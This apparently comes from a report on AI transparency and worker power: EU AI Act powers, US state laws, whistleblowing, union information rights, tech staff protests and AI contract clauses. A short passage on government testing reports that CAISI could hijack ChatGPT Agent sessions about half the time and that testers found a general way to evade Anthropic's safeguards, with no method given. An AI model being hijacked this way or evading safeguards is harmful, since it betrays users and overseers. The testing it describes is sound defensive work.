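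Companies revealed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Use and effects matter most to workers and public bodies. Most companies publish plenty of test results, but usually with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much better than the rest, as Emerson's theory would predict if business customers ask questions before they sign. But there were only four of them, and the index does not test why they disclose more. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, so they consider legal requirements.

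### The European Union's powers

Article 91 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, lets the Commission ask developers of general-purpose models for the documents the Act requires them to keep, and for any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The developer must supply the information, and the Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

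Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can appoint outside experts as evaluators. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because their questions could reveal what they suspect.

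These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not use them that spring when it tried to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can move on to an evaluation.

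How often it will do so depends partly on staff. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts (European Commission 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while campaigners wanted the office to use its powers early. The campaigners have a point, because developers will learn from the first few cases how complete their answers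 need to be.

All this information goes to the Commission. A worker who wants to know about an AI system has to rely on Article 26(7). *AI regulation in the EU and the world of work* (Moore, Petrucci and Muldoon, 2025) quotes its main requirement: before using a high-risk AI system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it. The employer must follow any EU or national rules on informing workers that apply. High-risk systems include those that help decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, that allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor performance. An insurer's drafting tool would probably fall outside these categories unless the insurer also used it to assess its claims handlers.

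The duty would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed it along with most other rules for high-risk systems. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* includes the amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July. For the employment systems that the Act lists as high-risk, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. Until then, European workers have to rely on national law and their own agreements. The Act allows both where they are more favourable to workers, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

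Moore and colleagues argue that the Act favours employers because it gives workers no way to reject a system outright. Article 26(7) supports their reading, since it requires employers to inform workers but not to get their consent. Its wording also does not require employers to disclose error rates or the developer's name. Even so, a works council that already has a legal right to negotiate over new technology could use the notice to start talks.

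### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so it excludes even highly capable models trained with less. Its main duties apply to developers of covered models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. When they release a new model, developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in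 imminent danger.

SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state. The public cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through public records requests, because the law exempts both. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, and keep the original for five years.

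New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then amended it to follow California's more closely. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident is shorter than California's, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Because both laws deal with disasters, they could help a state official worried about cyberattacks but offer little to a clerk who wants to know how a model scores her work.

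### Whistleblowers

A regulator that has to specify which documents it wants needs to know which ones exist. If an employee reports that a developer ran a certain test and left out the result, the regulator can ask for that result instead of making a general request for documents. Whistleblowers therefore matter more to regulators than one might expect from the number of reports.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers of the largest models may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. An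 engineer on another team who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality but helps less when a practice is dangerous and legal.

The EU's AI Office runs a reporting tool for people who work with AI developers, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation. An employee in San Francisco would find that protection hard to enforce against an American employer, so anonymity probably matters more there.

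Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but they must identify themselves and can't use it to report that a developer has broken its duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on those models can report such breaches through their own channel. That channel isn't open to a hospital that only uses one of the products, or to a patient harmed by its mistakes.

### What a US employer must tell a union

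In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act requires most private employers to bargain in good faith with their employees' union, and courts have long held that good faith includes giving the union information it needs. In 1956, in a case against Truitt Manufacturing, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer who claims in wage talks that it can't afford a raise may have to show evidence. In 1967, the Court upheld an order requiring Acme Industrial to tell a union about machinery the company had moved out of its plant, because the union needed the facts to decide whether to pursue a grievance.

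The threshold for relevance is low. Information about the pay and conditions of the workers the union represents counts as relevant without further argument. For anything else, such as a contract with a software vendor, the union has to explain why it is relevant. A union of claims handlers could ask which tasks an AI model performs, whether the insurer uses the model's records to discipline staff, and how often staff correct its drafts. An employer that wants to keep something confidential generally has to offer a compromise, such as a summary or a confidentiality agreement.

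*Detroit Edison v. NLRB*, a 1979 Supreme Court case, is a useful precedent for disputes about AI. The union wanted the questions from an aptitude test that had kept its members out of certain jobs, along with the members' answers and scores. The company feared that the questions would leak and make the test useless. The court held that the company did not have to give the union the test itself, or individual scores without the employees' consent. An employer could make a similar argument about the prompts and scoring rules of an AI hiring tool. But the company had already given the union studies of whether the test predicted job performance, and a union could ask for the same kind of evidence about an AI tool.

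The right has three large gaps. The union usually has to ask, so the right helps only if someone has noticed the system or thought to inquire. It does not cover workers without a union, and public employees depend on other laws. The employer can only hand over what it has or can reasonably get, and the developer, which knows most about the model, has no duty to give the union information.

### Testing by government institutes

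The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test frontier models, largely through agreements with the developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Testers usually get more access than customers do. They may receive an early version of a model, a version with fewer safeguards, or details of how the safeguards work.

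No law in either country requires a developer to submit a model for these tests. Refusing may still be risky, especially in the United States, where the government is also a large customer and used an export order in June 2026 to cut off access to Anthropic's newest models. The institutes are not regulators and cannot block a release based on their findings. They report their findings to the developer, which may fix the problem. They also publish some of their results, but often withhold details that would help an attacker.

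The findings can lead developers to change a model's safeguards. According to OpenAI, CAISI discovered in 2025 that an attacker could take over a session of ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for the user, about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported that government testers found a general method for evading its safeguards, and that it restructured the safeguards in response. Since both accounts come from the developers, they are good evidence that the testers caused the changes. But the companies also had strong reasons of their own to want these changes. A case in which a government test led a developer to give up something valuable would be better evidence of the institutes' influence.

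### The Ontario hospital arbitration

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) wanted the contract of 14,000 hospital employees to require hospitals to tell the union in advance about any "anticipated" use of AI. The union and the Ontario Hospital Association, which negotiates for the employers, went to arbitration in August 2026. The board rejected the clause, Global News reports.

The board reasoned that the contract's existing language on technological change already covered AI, and that advance notice would be too "onerous" for hospitals. It added that hospitals would find it nearly impossible to comply because AI was everywhere in high-tech equipment and was "often guarded as intellectual property by third parties".

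The union could not strike in response, because a 1965 law bans strikes in Ontario's hospitals and sends unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. The Ontario Nurses' Association, a different union, argues in *Ontario Nurses and Health-Care Workers Announce Constitutional Fight* (2026) that this lets employers avoid real negotiation, and that arbitrators mostly preserve the status quo. The Ontario Hospital Association, speaking for the employers, replies in *Ontario hospitals warn that labour disruption risks patient care* (2026) that the law followed strikes that seriously harmed patients, and that hospitals have negotiated several agreements with every other major hospital union over the past 15 years. Arbitrators in Ontario generally try to reproduce the deal the parties would have made if they could strike or lock staff out. This makes them cautious about new kinds of clause, which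 puts a union at a disadvantage if it wants a right that nobody has yet won elsewhere in the sector.

The board's objection about the burden was reasonable. A modern scanner may contain several AI components, and its maker may add more in a software update that the hospital barely notices, so a hospital could not list every use it might anticipate. But the union was presumably interested in tools that change its members' work, such as systems that transcribe consultations or draw up rotas. A clause that covered only those tools, and applied only once a hospital had decided to buy one, would have been far easier to comply with.

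The argument about intellectual property is weaker. A hospital can say that it plans to buy a transcription tool, and what staff will use it for, without revealing how the tool works. Vendors' secrecy is a better reason to withhold technical details than to withhold notice, which is what the union had asked for. The existing language on technological change may help, but such clauses usually take effect only when an employer introduces a change that affects jobs. By then the hospital may have already signed with the vendor.

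The decision has not deterred unions. OPSEU told Global News that it was proposing contract language on AI at nearly every bargaining table in the province, and the Canadian Union of Public Employees now tells its local branches to investigate how their employers use AI. A hospital union also asked for full transparency and consultation before any technological change in 2025 talks for 45,000 workers, according to Business Wire's *Union begins hospital contract talks for 45000 hospital workers today*. Unions elsewhere have won notice clauses through ordinary bargaining.

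### Secrecy and access

Developers have good reasons to keep some things secret. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without safeguards, and a detailed description of a filter helps people get past it. If test questions leak into training data, a model can score well on them without being any safer. Publishing training methods would also reveal trade secrets and let competitors benefit from research the company paid for. Answering requests takes time, which is harder for a small hospital to spare than for OpenAI.

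These reasons apply to some kinds of information much more than to others. Shevlane distinguishes facts from practical know-how. A developer can disclose one fact and hold back another, but sharing part of the know-how teaches the recipient either too little to use the technology or enough to misuse it. Shevlane compares a well-designed disclosure to a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. Workers and buyers mostly need facts, such as which tasks a system does, how often it fails, what data it collects about them and who can overrule it. Little of this would help a competitor build a model or an attacker break one.

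Regulators sometimes need the know-how, and the law can protect it when they have it. Experts who evaluate a model for the European Commission must keep business secrets confidential and follow security protocols. The Commission must also consider their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, and a developer can object to an expert whose independence it doubts. Leaks are still a risk, because thieves can target anyone with access to the weights, and each added person gives them another target. For the most dangerous models, that is a reason to test on the developer's computers rather than hand over a copy.

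However, confidentiality can keep other people from learning what the Commission knows. The Commission may learn that a model often invents facts in insurance letters, but its duty to protect business secrets may prevent it from telling the claims handlers who check those letters. They would have to ask the insurer, which may know little more about the model than the developer has published.

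## What employees of AI developers can change

A developer's engineers can usually learn about a model's faults without a right to information, and sometimes they know who is buying it. What they can do with that knowledge depends on how much the company needs them.

### Where the leverage comes from

A frontier developer depends on its researchers more than most employers depend on their staff, by Emerson's measure of need and alternatives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind worries so much about losing researchers that it hasn't had layoffs in years, and that new models may replace old ones in the time it takes to train a new hire. Steinhorn's sources are union supporters, who have reason to stress how hard they are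 to replace, but rivals' pay offers also suggest that researchers are hard to replace.

Staff also have information that journalists, customers and regulators want, and affect the company's reputation among potential hires.

Even an employee with scarce skills has limited power alone, because colleagues can usually cover for one researcher who leaves. A few hundred leaving together could halt work on a model, but each would prefer that others take the risk, especially if leaving means giving up unvested shares. Developers are also handing more of their research to AI, which may weaken employees' leverage over time.

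Employees can sign a petition, from which management can see how many of them object and get some idea of how many might leave. They can refuse to work on a particular project while trying to keep their jobs, or they can resign. They can also disclose information that outsiders can act on, or form a union, which is more permanent than a petition and has legal rights that a petition lacks.

### Project Maven

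Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's staff learned in 2018 that the company was working on it, more than 3,000 signed a petition against building "warfare technology" and about a dozen resigned (Fortune, 2018). The petition eventually reached roughly 4,000 signatures. Google replied that the contract was only a test on unclassified images and that the software flagged images for a human to review.

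That June, Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Around the same time, nine engineers refused to build an "air gap", which would have let Google's cloud run on computers cut off from other networks. Google needed the feature for sensitive government work, but postponed it.

This is the clearest success for staff at any large AI developer. Google withdrew a service from a customer, and the link to the protest is strong because the head of its cloud business reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. The contract was small, but it could have grown to $250 million a year, according to internal emails. In October 2018, Google also stopped competing for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit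 its new principles.

Google's staff succeeded in changing what their employer supplied, but only for a few years. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its website in February 2025, as Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* recounts, and it now sells an air-gapped cloud. The Pentagon also had other suppliers for Maven, and Palantir was among the companies that took over Google's work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* mentions reports that the US military has used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

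### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors ran the non-profit that controlled the company, and their duty was to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, even at the expense of investors. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. He returned less than a week after the dismissal, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

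The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so nobody who signed was risking unemployment, the usual obstacle to leaving together. Employees also had money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

The letter changed who would make later deployment decisions, though it did not directly change a deployment. Altman still runs the company three years later. Investors and Microsoft pressed for the same result, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. But the directors could not use their formal control, because a board could hardly run an AI company with almost no employees.

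A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown in trust and found that worries about product safety had not caused it, so the people who remember this as a victory over a cautious board go too far. But the board was the only body that could have stopped a release against management's wishes, and the staff helped to remove most of its members. Their letter complained that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Employees can force a company to be less careful as well as more careful, and their shares may give them a reason to prefer less caution.

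### Protests over Israeli military contracts

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California to demand that the company end it. Google dismissed 28 people, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), and kept the contract. The protest involved few enough people for Google to replace them, and the dismissals showed other employees that they could lose their jobs for joining in. tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin has since brought a legal claim for unfair dismissal after protesting against work for Israel, and that Google disputes the claim.

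On 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had cut off cloud storage and some AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had campaigned against such work for more than a year, but that does not by itself show that their campaign caused the decision.

The order of events suggests that press reporting was a more important cause of Microsoft's decision than employee protest. In May 2025, Microsoft responded to concerns among employees and the public with a review, which found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft announced a second review nine days later. The most disruptive protests,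 an encampment at its headquarters and a sit-in at Smith's office, came after that announcement, and Microsoft dismissed four employees over them. Smith thanked the Guardian when he announced the decision. Microsoft said it could not have obtained the information the Guardian's sources had without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

Protest alone had therefore produced a review that changed nothing, while specific evidence in the press led to a change within two months. But the Guardian had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees probably contributed by disclosing what they knew. The protests may also have made the story harder to ignore. Microsoft gave up little by its decision, since the unit had reportedly already moved its data elsewhere and the company continued to work with other parts of the Israeli military.

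### The 2026 letter to Google

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to refuse all classified military work. About 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google went ahead with a deal that lets the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) contrasted this outcome with Maven and judged that the staff's leverage now looked limited. One reason may be that few people signed. The table compares four staff letters, using Alphabet's total headcount for Google.

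| Letter | Signers | Workforce | Share | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on Project Maven (2018) | about 4,000 | about 85,000 | 5% | Google let the contract end |
| OpenAI, on Altman's dismissal (2023) | over 700 | about 770 | over 90% | Altman returned |
| DeepMind, on military contracts (2024) | 200 | about 4,000 | 5% | No change |
| Google, on classified work (2026) | over 600 | about 190,000 | 0.3% | Google made the deal |

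The share of employees who signed can't fully explain the outcomes. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that about 5% of the division signed the 2024 letter, much the same share as signed over Maven, but the 2024 letter achieved nothing. The market had also changed. By 2026, OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted comparable Pentagon contracts, with Anthropic the main exception. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have gone to any of the other four, and an engineer who quit in protest would have found fewer employers without such a contract.

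Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind and one of the objectors, wrote a 25-page alternative to the deal, with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the models. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff. Turner wrote in Transformer that they never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a Signal group that the deal had been signed.

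Turner had also asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to use his influence. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner argues that Dean could have stopped the deal, or forced restrictions into it, by threatening to leave. This is plausible, since Emerson expected a group's most valued members to depend on it least. But Dean doesn't seem to have made the threat, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, which risked his position at Google much less than threatening to leave would have.

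### Leaving in public

Turner resigned in June 2026. Several DeepMind colleagues followed that autumn, including the researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori. Both argued that Google could not properly oversee how the military used its models on classified networks, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Google said that it reviews such contracts against its policies and AI principles. It has not withdrawn from any of the contracts they objected to.

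The resignations did lead Google to relax a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal internal disclosure in September, without result. On 21 October, Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, and Kirsch published the clause the same day. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. By 3 November, Google had dropped the lifelong restriction for new hires, though existing contracts stayed as they were, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn reports that Google is now considering amending those too.

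The contrast between September and October is good evidence that publicity caused the change. OpenAI had given way in a similar case in May 2024, within a week of press reports that it could take vested shares from departing staff who refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Neither concession changed how a model was released or used, so both fail the first question of the test. But both concessions make it less risky for the next employee to speak. British law already overrides contract terms that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

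Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns about the whole AI industry. He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly in the race to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly agreed and added that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

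Coxon accepted that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that he considered Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but thought no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. If he is right, a single developer's staff can't get what they want from their employer, because an employer that agreed would fall behind its competitors. No change in Anthropic's releases can be traced to his departure. Hubinger's reply may matter more to regulators, because he still worked at Anthropic and knew its plans.

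Resignations also hurt those who stay. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that their departure weakens the opposition inside. Liguori had been part of the effort to form a union at DeepMind. By resigning, she drew attention to the union's cause but gave up her vote in the ballot.

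### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The Communication Workers Union's *Google Workers* traces interest in unions at Google's British offices to the mass layoffs of early 2023. At DeepMind, the push for a union began when Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, which would give the union the right to bargain on behalf of staff. The result was 98% in favour. The CWU and a larger union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them jointly. They had four demands:

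- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries;
- the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent body to oversee ethics;
- a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Some staff also discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Gemini.

Google turned down the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) that this opened a 20-working-day window, which the two sides could extend. The talks went badly. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees who wanted a union and those who did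 not.

On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The organisers told colleagues they expected a ballot in the coming months. The committee normally has ten working days to accept or reject an application, but can take longer. On 1 December, Steinhorn still described the vote as upcoming and gave no date.

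Reports differ on how many people the union would represent. In May, the CWU said more than 1,000 workers, and most newspapers said about 1,000 or at least 1,000. In November, WIRED reported roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn said 1,200. The earlier figures look like rounded estimates, and 1,200 is compatible with "more than 1,000". Steinhorn may also be counting the whole London office, not just the product-focused roles. The number could also come from Google, because once the committee notifies an employer of an application, the employer has five working days to list everyone in the proposed group, and the committee tells the union how many names there are. The official count will settle the group's size, because it determines who can vote.

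Recent changes in the law help the unions. *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications made since 30 October 2026, requires only 10% of the group to be union members, or 120 people out of 1,200. Since April, a union has also needed only a simple majority of the votes cast, so if 600 people vote, 301 votes are enough. The old rules also required support from 40% of the whole group, or 480 people, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*.

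The 98% result is weak evidence of how such a ballot would go, because only CWU members, rather than employees in general, took part (Fortune, 2026). In November, staff at the British offices of Rockstar Games voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). DeepMind's staff may be more sympathetic to a union, but if they voted against recognition, the same unions could not apply again for three years.

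The drive has not yet changed any deployment. Google's only visible concession was the talks through Acas, which it described as a standard next step.

### What Google would have to bargain over

If the unions win, Google will have to bargain with them over pay, hours and holidays, and consult them about training. Recognition also gives unions some rights to information. If the two sides can't agree on what the employer should provide, the union can ask the committee to order disclosure, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains. Such an order might cover pay data, but is unlikely to cover the text of a Pentagon contract.

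Military use is not on this list. Google maintains that staff can't use collective bargaining to decide which contracts it accepts. It is right about the legal minimum, but it is free to agree to more. Recognition at Rockstar, for instance, would have given staff a right to be consulted on new uses of AI. Unions would have to win any such extension through pressure, and even on pay the law requires an employer only to negotiate, not to agree.

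Striking over military contracts would be risky in Britain, where a union that calls a strike has legal protection only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or the allocation of work. In 1977, a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal found that this was not a trade dispute and granted an order against the union. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested the outcome might have been different if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

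Of the four demands at DeepMind, that distinction favours the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. This right concerns what an employee's job includes, so the unions could plausibly bargain for it, and perhaps strike for it, as a term of employment. The demand to end sales to the Israeli military is about the company's choice of customers. Judges have since warned that a union can't turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by drafting a contract clause, so even the right to refuse could end up in court.

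### Whether staff should have this power

Employers have a serious argument against employee pressure over military contracts. In 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract worth about $480 million to supply augmented-reality headsets to the US Army. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. On this view, elected governments decide how to defend the country, and a few hundred well-paid engineers have no mandate to overrule them. Google spokeswoman Jenn Crider made a related point in April 2026, saying that the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI companies. She added that Google opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

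Managers can add that they are responsible for the whole business, and that petitioners may not speak for their colleagues. At DeepMind, 95% of the staff did not sign the 2024 letter, although some may have agreed with it but feared for their jobs.

The democratic argument is strongest when a company is dealing with its own government. It is weaker at DeepMind, where many of the objectors live in Britain and have no vote in the United States or Israel. Employers also sometimes overstate the argument, because an elected government's decision to buy a system does not oblige every company to sell it one. Google claims the right to choose its contracts by weighing benefits against risks. The underlying disagreement is often about who within the company should make that choice.

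A right of refusal for individuals avoids part of this problem, because management still decides whether to take the contract. British law already gives a similar right to doctors and nurses who object to abortion. They can decline to take part in one, except in an emergency, while the health service continues to provide abortions. If only a few people at DeepMind used such a right, it would do little to stop a military contract, because Google could give the work to someone else. But if most of the engineers with the necessary skills refused, Google might have to drop the project, and the right would give them much of the power over contracts that Google refuses to bargain about.

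## What unions and works councils win where AI is used

The unions at Google DeepMind want to bargain with a developer, but most unions that negotiate over AI do so with a deployer. A deployer controls how staff use the model, what the software records about them, and what happens to people whose work the model takes over, but it can't change the model itself. A union of claims handlers could get an insurer to have a person check every claim refusal the model drafts. If the model keeps inventing facts, the union can only press the insurer to complain to the developer or stop using the model.

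A union loses bargaining power once a model can do its members' jobs, so contract clauses on AI should be easier to win before then. When Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023, ChatGPT had been out for five months, and no studio could have used it to replace the writers.

US labour law gives unions another reason to negotiate specific clauses. Employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but the courts let management make some business decisions alone and require bargaining only over their effects on staff. In 1981, the Supreme Court held that First National Maintenance, a cleaning company, did not have to bargain over its decision to drop a customer, only over the effects on the workers it dismissed. A company could argue that buying an AI tool is a similar decision. A contract that requires notice and talks before the purchase avoids much of that argument.

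### How a clause works

Suppose the insurer wants a model to start drafting refusals in June, and its union contract has a full set of AI terms. The terms would apply roughly in this order.

1. **Notice.** The insurer tells the union about the tool, perhaps 60 days before using it. Much depends on which tools count. The Ontario arbitrators rejected a clause that covered any anticipated use of AI, but a clause limited to tools with a "material" effect on jobs lets the employer decide at first whether it applies.
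2. **Consultation or bargaining.** If the duty is to consult, the insurer has to hear the union's views. If it is to bargain, the insurer has to negotiate in good faith. It doesn't have to reach agreement in either case, unless the contract gives the union a veto.
3. **Limits on use.** The insurer might agree not to discipline anyone on the basis of the model's records.
4. **Human review.** A handler reads the claim file before a refusal goes out, and has the authority and the time to overrule the draft.
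5. **Job protection.** The insurer retrains or reassigns handlers it no longer needs, or pays them more if it dismisses them.
6. **Grievance and arbitration.** If the insurer skips one of these steps, the union files a written complaint, called a grievance. Managers answer it, and if the union is not satisfied it can take the case to an arbitrator whom both sides have accepted.

An arbitrator interprets the contract and can't add terms to it, so a vague promise to use AI responsibly is of little use in arbitration. American courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision. But most US contracts ban strikes while they are in force, and employees usually have to follow a disputed instruction until their case is settled. The insurer could therefore keep using the model until the arbitration ends.

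### What recent contracts contain

| Agreement | Notice and talks | Limits on use | Jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 and 2026 | Studios disclose AI-generated material they give to writers; since 2026, they also notify the union when they license scripts to train a public AI system | Studios can't require writers to use AI | AI-generated text can't reduce a writer's credit |
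| Hollywood actors, 2023 and 2026 | Talks before a synthetic performer takes a human role | Consent for certain uses of a digital replica | Payment for certain uses of a replica |
| CBS News 24/7 | Notice of new generative AI systems; bargaining over their impact | Staff can withhold their bylines from AI-produced work | 1.5 times standard severance if AI causes a layoff |
| Toronto school bus drivers, 2026 | (none reported) | AI alerts and scores can't be the only basis for discipline | (none reported) |
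| Oakland city workers, 2026 | (demanded; outcome not reported) | (demanded; outcome not reported) | Retraining or reassignment instead of layoffs |

The Hollywood agreements deal with who counts as the author of a script and who controls an actor's image. Under the 2023 writers' contract, a studio can't hand a writer an AI-written draft and pay only for a rewrite, because AI output doesn't count as source material. Writers may use AI if the studio consents. The actors won a requirement that studios get their consent and pay them for digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of real performers.

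The 2026 contracts mostly add detail to these rules. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists new terms on the security and transfer of actors' replicas, and restrictions on replicas of minors. The directors' contract confirmed their creative authority over AI-generated footage and added an employer-funded training programme.

The Writers Guild's new licensing term comes closest to an AI developer's deployment decisions. In 2023, the guild only reserved the right to argue that studios may not use scripts to train AI. Studios must now notify the guild in writing when they license scripts to another company to train a commercial model that the public can use, and the guild can discuss the licence and possible payment. The guild can't block the licence, but it will learn which developers are buying its members' work.

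Actors have also dealt with a developer directly. The studios' promises on replicas do not bind members of the public who use video generators, and soon after OpenAI released its Sora 2 video app in the autumn of 2025, users made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, then reached a deal with OpenAI on the misuse of actors' likenesses, and OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards (Mills Rodrigo, 2025, *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI*). The case passes the first question of the test of influence because a safeguard changed for every user of the app. The union's contribution is harder to judge, since Cranston and the big talent agencies signed the same joint statement and OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to avoid a fight with Hollywood.

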